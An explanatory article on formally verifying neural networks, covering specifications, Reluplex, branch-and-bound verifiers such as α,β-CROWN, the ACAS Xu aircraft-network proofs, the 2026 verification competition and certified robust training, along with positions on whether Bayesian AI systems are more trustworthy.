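# Can neural networks be verified safe, and are Bayesian systems more worthy of trust?

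## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove that a trained neural network will behave as required on every input in a specified set. It grew out of formal verification, the older practice of proving that a program or circuit meets its specification. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) traces the work on neural networks back to two papers from 2017. The field has held a yearly competition since 2020, and the report on the seventh round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still calls neural network verification an open problem.

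Researchers disagree about what could justify trusting a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some look for proofs, and others have shown that proofs are in general very hard or impossible to get. A group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a different kind of system, one that reasons by the rules of probability. The group argues that such systems could come with guarantees that ordinary networks cannot.

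### A network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or sensor readings) and returns another list. In between, the numbers pass through layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of numbers called weights, adds a second set called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every result:

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

Here z_{i−1} is the input list, z_i the output list, W_i the weights and b_i the biases. In the networks that people verify, σ is most often the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a collection of examples. After that they stay fixed, and the network is a definite function f that anyone with the file can inspect exactly.

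Inspection doesn't get one very far. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, compares two tiny networks of the same shape: two inputs, three ReLU units, one output. In the first, every weight is 0, 1 or −1, and the network computes

max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The second network, which has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, is close to the maximum for some inputs but not for others. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). For (−5, −5), all three ReLU units output zero, so only the final bias remains and the network returns 0.07 instead of −5. For (100, 0), it returns 107.9 instead of 100.

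That second network has thirteen parameters, and a patient person can work out by hand what it outputs for every input. But the work can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off, and the network is a different linear function for each combination. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The aircraft networks described below have 300 ReLUs each, so each could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

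### The verification problem

Since nobody can read the behaviour off the weights, verification starts with a statement of what the behaviour must be. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write every such problem in one form:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

Verifying a neural network means proving that for every input in a set X, the network's output lies in a set Y. The specification consists of X, the inputs the claim covers, and Y, the acceptable outputs. A single input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample and refutes the claim.

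The most studied specification is robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light in which turning a single pixel green makes the network classify the light as green. A robustness property rules out such flips within a stated distance. Take a photograph x₀ with the correct label i\*, and set

X = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε} and Y = {y : y_{i\*} > y_j for every other label j}.

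X contains every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε, and Y contains every output in which the correct label scores highest. Verification may give only a partial answer. For one photograph of a "keep right" sign, a method that Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe proved that no change up to a distance of 1.463 could alter the decision. Its lowest upper bound on the safe distance was about 3, so the exact limit between those two figures remained unknown.

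Control systems call for specifications of another sort. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take in the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading and the two speeds. They return a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score wins. One specification says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. Its X consists of every encounter in which

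- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away,
- it lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead,
- it is flying almost straight at the aircraft, and
- the aircraft is doing at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960.

At those speeds the gap closes in under a second. Y is the set of outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

That specification is precise but narrow. It excludes only one bad advisory in one kind of encounter. It does not cover whether an aircraft that follows the advisories will miss the intruder, a question Katz and colleagues left to later work.

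Many things that people want from a network can't be treated this way. Bollig gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. It should call a dog a dog, but it is enormously hard to state mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could do it probably wouldn't need the network. Other requirements can be written as formulas, such as that two loan applicants who differ only in, say, gender get the same decision, or that a small network always picks the same class as the large one it is meant to replace. For a system that converses in ordinary language and must never help anybody do serious harm, writing down Y looks at least as hard as it is for the dog classifier. Much of the disagreement over how to make advanced AI trustworthy starts from that difficulty.

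### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A sound verifier never returns "holds" when the property is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns "holds" or "violated", and any violation it reports is real. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "holds" is complete under Liu and colleagues' wording of the definition.

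Bollig's first network, which computes the maximum exactly, shows how a sensible verifier can be sound but incomplete. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and ask whether the output ever exceeds 1. It never does. But suppose the verifier saves time by tracking only the range of each unit. The first unit, max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and the second, max(x₂, 0), each lie between 0 and 1, and the third is always 0. The verifier therefore calculates that the output lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to settle the question, because it ignores the fact that a large x₂ makes the first unit small. The verifier can prove that the output stays below 2.1, but it has to return "unknown" for the limit of 1.

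Definitions differ slightly on whether a verifier that answers "violated" in that situation is sound. Under Liu and colleagues' definition it is, because it has not certified a false property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a sound verifier produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples.

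The field puts soundness ahead of completeness, as the scoring of its yearly competition shows. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. Each problem also has a time limit, so a complete verifier that runs out of time scores no better than an incomplete one that answers "unknown". Both terms describe algorithms that use exact real numbers, but computers round their numbers. Katz and colleagues added checks on the rounding error in their verifier and acknowledged that these increase confidence without guaranteeing soundness.

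### Proofs, probabilities and tests

A proof that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X covers inputs that testing would miss, since X usually contains infinitely many. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for the neural networks because they could still give a faulty advisory for an input between the tested points. Testing is still useful because a single failure disproves the claim that f(x) always lies in Y, and people can judge a sample of outputs by eye even when nobody knows how to define Y.

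A guarantee can also be probabilistic. If none of the 1.5 million encounters had gone wrong, and each had been an independent draw from the same mix of encounters that the aircraft will meet in service, elementary statistics would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate of bad advisories is below 2 in a million. That would be enough for many purposes. But the figure holds only if the draws are independent and the mix is the same. An adversary who seeks out a bad encounter would violate these assumptions, as would a change in the traffic. Without them, 1.5 million good encounters would be evidence from tests rather than a guarantee.

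"Probabilistic" can also have a stricter meaning, a proof about a probability. For a toy network with two inputs, Kwiatkowska and Zhang wanted to show that at least 90 per cent of a square of inputs leads to the intended class. Their algorithm found regions in which every input provably does so, and these regions cover 94.3 per cent of the square. The proof involves no sampling or confidence level, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* notes that soundness and completeness have analogues for verifiers of this type. The 94.3 per cent figure depends on an assumption only when someone uses it as a forecast, because real inputs may not be spread evenly over the square.

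### Bayes' rule

Bayesian reasoning attaches probabilities to theories. A theory, or hypothesis, is one candidate account of how the observed data arise. Its prior is the probability it has before the data come in, and its posterior is the probability it has afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) = P(D | T) · P(T) / Σ P(D | T′) · P(T′),

where the sum runs over all the theories under consideration, T included. P(T) is the prior, P(T | D) the posterior, and P(D | T) the probability that the data would have had if T were true.

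Suppose an engineer has two theories about a collision-avoidance network. The first is that it gives a bad advisory in 1 per cent of close encounters, and the second is that it does so in 10 per cent. She gives the first a prior probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. She then observes one encounter, in which the advisory is bad. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a bad advisory under that theory gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the first and 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 for the second. Dividing each by their sum, 0.019, gives posteriors of about 0.47 and 0.53. One observation has raised the probability of the second theory from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. Twenty good advisories in a row would then lower it to about 14 per cent.

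The posterior also yields predictions. Just after the bad advisory, the engineer's probability that the next one will also be bad is 0.47 × 1 per cent plus 0.53 × 10 per cent, or about 5.7 per cent. The engineer could act on this number, for instance by grounding the aircraft whenever the probability exceeds some limit.

The answer in this example depends on the prior and on the list of theories, which matters for everything people want to build on the example. An engineer who had started at fifty-fifty would now put the worse theory at 91 per cent. If the network fails only in fog, and no theory on the list mentions fog, no amount of data will add one that does.

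"Bayesian" can mean different things when applied to neural networks. In a Bayesian neural network, the competing theories are settings of the weights, and the output comes with a measure of uncertainty. Ordinary networks lack this measure and can be overconfident. Kwiatkowska and Zhang see the appeal, but they reported in 2023 that methods for certifying Bayesian neural networks did not scale beyond small ones and that standard Bayesian inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. In Bengio's proposal, the theories are about the world, and a large network is trained to approximate their posterior probabilities. That network is also a function fixed by learned weights, so someone has to check how good the approximation is.

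### The positions

Five answers to the question of trust recur in the literature.

- Katz, Barrett, Liu, Kwiatkowska and the competition's entrants pursue property-by-property verification, in which trust rests on proofs that a particular network meets a particular specification.
- Complexity theorists, and more sweepingly the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, hold that computation itself sets limits, so that no method can verify every network or every property that matters.
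- Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and David Dalrymple want developers to design AI systems for proof from the outset, so that each comes with a safety argument that a machine can check.
- Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, the non-profit organisation he founded, propose systems that approximate a Bayesian posterior and block actions whose estimated probability of harm is too high.
- Many of the people who build and evaluate today's systems think that trust will have to come from tests and from explanations of what goes on inside the networks.

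Researchers do not divide into opposing camps on these questions. *Reluplex*, which introduced one of the first practical verifiers, also proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The two results are compatible because the network an engineer wants to verify may not be a worst case. Bengio and Barrett have both backed the programme of design for proof.

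Proponents of Bayesian systems usually argue that a system which approximates the right posterior closely enough could support a bound on the probability of harm, under assumptions that can be written down. The stronger claim, that only Bayesian systems deserve trust, is false for narrow tasks, since Katz and colleagues proved the "clear of conflict" property for 42 ordinary neural networks without using Bayesian methods. The cautious claim is harder to dismiss because it concerns systems for which nobody knows how to formally specify the acceptable outputs.

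## How exact proofs about networks are found

Progress since 2017 is the best argument for verifying networks one property at a time. Before then, as Katz and colleagues noted, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their tool, Reluplex, then settled nearly all the properties they tried on aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each, though some took days. By 2026, three verifiers could settle each of those properties within about two minutes.

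Katz, Barrett, Kwiatkowska and the team behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, claim that a computer can find exact answers about many useful properties of real networks, though they don't claim to be able to verify every network. When a property is false, the search usually finds a specific input that violates it, which an engineer can use.

### Two cases for every ReLU

Each ReLU is either on or off. Once a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network computes a single linear function on the part of X where those states occur. If linear inequalities describe X and Y, the verifier can look for a counterexample in that part by solving a system of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, does this efficiently.

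A small example will serve for the rest of this section. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

With both ReLUs on, y = 2x₁. With only the first on, y = x₁ + x₂, and with only the second on, y = x₁ − x₂. With both off, y = 0. None of these can exceed 2, and y equals 2 whenever x₁ = 1, so the maximum is exactly 2.

Listing every combination works for two ReLUs but not for 300, so a practical verifier must rule out nearly all the cases without checking them individually.

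### Reluplex

In 2016 Kwiatkowska and three colleagues tried to prove robustness by checking a finite set of points in place of an input's infinite neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues objected that such a result holds only if the chosen points represent everything between them. Their own method, Reluplex, does not rely on that assumption.

The algorithm searches for a counterexample. It assigns each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output value to differ from what the ReLU would compute for that input.

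1. Set every variable to 0.
2. If a variable lies outside its permitted range, move it back inside and adjust others so that the network's linear equations still hold.
3. If the two variables of a ReLU disagree, change one to match the other.
4. Use the equations to narrow the ranges along the way. A ReLU whose input can now only be positive, or only negative, has a known state and needs no case distinction.
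5. If the same ReLU has needed repair five times, split the problem in two, with that ReLU on in one branch and off in the other.
6. If the ranges in a branch contradict each other, abandon it and return to the split that caused the contradiction.

The search stops when all the variables agree, which yields a counterexample, or when every branch has ended in a contradiction, which proves the property.

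Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The output starts at 0, which is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5. The first hidden unit must then return 0.5, but its input is still 0. Raising that input to 0.5 forces x to 0.5 and the second unit's input to −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, which is correct for that input. All the constraints now hold, so the algorithm has found an answer, x = 0.5, without any splits.

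The aircraft networks did require splits, but Katz and colleagues often found that once the algorithm had split on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the narrowed ranges fixed all the others as active or inactive.

### Mixed-integer encoding

Another approach leaves the case distinction to a general-purpose optimiser. For a ReLU with input z and output h, one adds a variable d that must be either 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as any value that z or −z can take:

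h ≥ 0, h ≤ M·d, z ≤ M·d, −M(1 − d) ≤ z − h ≤ M(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, so the ReLU is on. Setting d = 0 forces h = 0 and z ≤ 0, so it is off. This encoding turns the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers have spent decades improving commercial solvers for such programs.

These solvers usually begin by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a first bound. Where that bound isn't good enough, the solver tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately. The size of M affects how tight the first bound is. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ always stay between −2 and 2, so M = 2 is large enough, and the first bound is y ≤ 3. Using M = 100 is also correct, but without other constraints it gives a first bound of 101.

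Katz and colleagues used a very large M when they compared Reluplex with the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple queries about two of the aircraft networks. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast when it could avoid splitting and timed out whenever it couldn't. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds. Eight queries with one encoding are too little evidence to reject the mixed-integer approach, and according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, after computing tight ranges for the hidden units.

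### Branch and bound

Most of the leading verifiers now start from bounds and split the problem into cases only when the bounds don't settle it. Interval bounds take the least computation. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns at most 2 and y is at most 4. Reaching 4 would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that both expressions contain the same x₂.

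Linear bounds remember. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU stays on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

It also stays on or above the lines h = 0 and h = z, and the three lines enclose a triangle, hence the name "triangle relaxation". With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two ReLUs gives

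y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the result is tighter than the interval bound. CROWN, the method underlying α,β-CROWN, keeps track of such terms through all the layers of a network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how CROWN works backwards from the output until it has an upper and a lower bound, each a linear function of the original input.

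Now suppose the specification says that y is at most 2.5. This is true, but the triangle relaxation can't prove it. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both ReLUs really return 1, yet the triangles also permit 1.5 for each, which adds up to 3. So the verifier splits on the first ReLU. If it is off, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2, and that branch is finished. If it is on, y = x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the relaxation still allows 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. That branch needs a second split, which leaves three cases in all:

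- first ReLU off: y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2;
- first on, second off: y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2;
- both on: y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Every case stays below 2.5, so the property holds. The method checked three cases here instead of four, because the first branch closed before the second ReLU had to be split. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a branch that closes after 20 splits settles up to 2²⁸⁰ combinations at once.

(The split is necessary only for relaxations that treat one ReLU at a time. A relaxation of both ReLUs together could reach 2 directly, but joint relaxations take more work to compute.)

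A verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Splitting the square at x₂ = 0 lowers the linear bound to about 2.67, which is still too high, but splitting it into four equal strips lowers the bound to 2.4, which proves the claim. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that this strategy suits control tasks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. An image with 3,072 input values has too many dimensions to split this way.

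The Greek letters in α,β-CROWN stand for two refinements. When a later layer subtracts a ReLU's output, an upper bound on the result requires a lower bound on the ReLU, and any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is valid. The α part tunes these slopes, one per ReLU, to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β part uses the condition that defines each branch of a split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that without this condition a split may not tighten the bounds, because bound propagation handles each ReLU separately. Suppose a branch is defined by x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and the verifier needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂. Over the whole square the bound is 3. Within the branch, −β(x₁ + x₂) is never negative when β ≥ 0, so an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂) is also an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂. With β = 1 this expression equals x₁, and the bound falls to 1.

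Because these calculations are matrix multiplications, a graphics processor (GPU) can bound up to hundreds of thousands of branches in a single pass, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. The number of branches can still grow exponentially, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers slow that growth by tightening the bounds after every split. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) also solve an exact description of the ReLUs to find how badly the network can actually behave. The search can then stop early, once this result is close enough to the bounds. They report substantial speedups over mixed-integer verification on small image classifiers.

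### The aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu prototype originally chose its advisories from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace the table take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues drew up ten properties and tested each on the networks it applied to.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
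| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
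| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
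| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 refutations and 5 failures in about ten days of computing. Property 3 took an average of 1,240 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

The two properties were false for different reasons: the network was at fault in one case and the specification in the other. Property 8 failed because, for at least one input, the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already hinted at the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The specification didn't allow for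 this, and the verifier could only detect the disagreement, not which side was wrong.

Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five inputs of one network. Proof time depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood around the input. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. Proving that no small change matters anywhere in the input space requires two copies of the network, and hence twice as many ReLUs. They managed this only for small networks.

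### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition was larger than the one before it. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks (sets of related problems) in the regular track, plus 9 in an extended track. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The regular track had 3,373 problems in all.

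Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, up to a total of six hours. The limit per problem was 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. Each tool ran on one rented machine with at most one GPU.

α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the regular problems, about 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. Vibecheck followed with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

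The results vary by type of network more than the total suggests. The table gives the best tool's results on six regular benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Proved | Refuted | Posed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the system never leaves its safe region | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | the ten properties above | 139 | 47 | 186 |
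| Predictors of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | robustness, monotonicity, expected output ranges | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | no nearby image changes the label | 25 | 127 | 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | no nearby image changes the label | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | the car appears at about the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 21 |

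α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a French tool, PyRAT, each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Better hardware accounts for some of that gain, but the methods have also changed a lot in nine years.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators can be much larger than the CIFAR-100 classifiers, yet the tools settled nearly all the generator problems. One likely reason is that only five input numbers vary. In the CORA row, the tools settled 84 per cent of the problems, but mostly by finding counterexamples.

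The share solved also depends on which problems people submit. Sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters account for 1,080 of the 3,373 problems. By contrast, the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out every image that a basic version of CROWN could handle. One new benchmark deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 out of 60 on that benchmark.

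A tool called SuperSimple, which does no splitting, helps show how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if neither settles the problem. It settled 1,551 problems, or 46 per cent. On the CIFAR-100 networks it found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winner, but it proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Two benchmarks include problems with known answers or planted counterexamples to catch unsound tools. The organisers eventually want to require an independently checkable proof for every "holds" verdict.

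### Spreading the work over several processors

Branches are easy to divide among processors because each one is a separate problem. *FocusBranch* (2026) does this on four GPUs to prove that changing a few pixels of an image cannot alter its label, and describes the parallel processing as routine.

Verifying a network is harder when the computation doesn't fit into the memory of one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tackle this problem with two techniques borrowed from the training of large models, which they tested on two GPUs.

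The first, tensor parallelism, divides the weights and the bound calculations between the GPUs. On a network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. That experiment measured only memory use and did not verify any property of the network. In deeper networks, the GPUs would have to exchange data at every step to keep the linear bounds exact, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead for some hidden layers. The bounds remained valid but became much looser. For a competition network that needed three divided sections, they were off by up to 792, which makes them useless for most purposes.

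The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights among the GPUs and reassembles each layer just before it is needed. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. A proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks was completed with this method. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable α values, which the verifier keeps for every neuron, take up more memory than the weights. Neither technique was designed to divide these values, so adding GPUs alone will not extend the proofs to much larger networks.

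### How far this is from frontier models

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. The 18 problems for this network range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion.

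The gap is wider when language models are compared only with networks of the same type. Language models are transformers, whose layers use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all parts of the input. The competition includes two transformers that classify small photographs, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, kept them to two or three layers because transformers are so difficult to verify. The networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the property being verified allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255.

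For systems that handle language, verifiers currently work on small components. The competition's two sentence classifiers have 128 hidden ReLUs each. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark represents in 30 dimensions. The specification is a box containing the numbers for the original sentence and for variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but it doesn't cover the language model or rewordings that land outside the box. The designers suggest that verified classifiers could screen what reaches a larger model.

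## Guarantees for larger networks

The methods described so far try to prove things about a network that has already been trained. Researchers who want guarantees for larger networks take one of two approaches. Some train the network so that bounds that are inexact but quick to compute are enough for a proof. Others leave the network as it is, add random noise to its inputs, and accept a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence instead of with certainty.

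### Putting the bound into the loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network scores the correct label poorly. For an input x with correct label y, let m_i(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x) be the margin by which the correct label beats label i. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

L(x) = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^{−m_i(x)}).

To make a network robust, one would like to minimise the largest value of L within distance ε of x. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that computing this worst case is as hard as exact verification, but lower and upper bounds on it are easy to compute. An attack searches the neighbourhood for an input with a high loss, and the worst case is at least as large as the loss it finds. Interval bounds give a lower limit on each margin, and putting those limits into the formula for L gives an upper bound on the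 worst case.

If there are two labels and the true worst margin is 0.5, an attack might get the margin down to 0.8, while interval arithmetic can only show that it stays above −1. The losses are then 0.37 for the attack, 0.47 for the true worst case and 1.31 for the bound.

Certified training includes the bound in what it minimises. A common version mixes the two ends:

L_train = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound.

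With α = 0 this is adversarial training, which makes a network hard to attack but gives no proof. With α = 1 it is pure interval training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the attack term with one that makes the network imitate an adversarially trained "teacher".

The bound term changes which function the network learns. The example from the previous section, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), never exceeds 2, but its interval bound is 4. The function 2·ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum, and its interval bound is exactly 2. Certified training favours functions like 2·ReLU(x₁), even if the other one fits the data better. (They do differ: at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 the first returns 1 and the simpler one returns 0.)

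The usual testing ground is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change of up to ε in each colour value alters the label. Melis and colleagues collected these figures, in per cent:

| Training | Ordinary, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
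|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| Attack and interval terms mixed (MTL-IBP) | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| De Palma's method with a teacher (CC-Dist) | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet, a special architecture | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| AD-CERT's teacher, adversarial training only | 88.67 | about 0 | 73.55 | about 0 |

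The bottom row shows why the bound is useful. At 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed to fool the teacher on 72.41 per cent of the images, but α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds for each image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. The teacher may well be more robust than the networks above it in the table, but nobody can prove it. With AD-CERT, making the proofs possible lowers ordinary accuracy by about nine points at 2/255 and twenty at 8/255.

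Comparing single rows can mislead, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, traced the whole trade-off for four methods, with 300 trial settings per method and benchmark. At 8/255 they found only marginal progress since interval training was introduced, and plain interval training was still among the best choices when ordinary accuracy matters most. They also criticise the field's habit of tuning settings on the same test images used for the final score. When they tuned on separate images, the results were worse for every method. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new images.

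Size also limits certified training. The table's ReLU networks for CIFAR-10 have seven layers. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method reached 28.62 per cent ordinary accuracy and 14.12 per cent certified accuracy for changes of only 1/255.

### How far loose bounds can go

Training with interval bounds works best, which is surprising because they are the loosest bounds in common use. De Palma attributes this to their relative smoothness. With a tighter relaxation, the loss changes less continuously as the weights change, which makes training by many small adjustments harder.

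This looseness limits what interval bounds can prove, however the network is trained. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval bounds can't prove. They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, all 2 apart and at most proportional to 1/α in number, that no such network can be shown to classify robustly within α using interval bounds. Classifying these points robustly is possible, because neighbourhoods of radius α around them don't touch.

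The theorems apply only to interval bounds used on their own. A verifier that also splits the problem into cases can overcome the limits they describe, so Melis and colleagues train with intervals and then verify with α,β-CROWN.

There is also a limit to how tight a relaxation can be if it treats one ReLU at a time. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) computed the best bounds that such relaxations can give. Even these bounds closed little of the gap between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the robustness measured by attacks.

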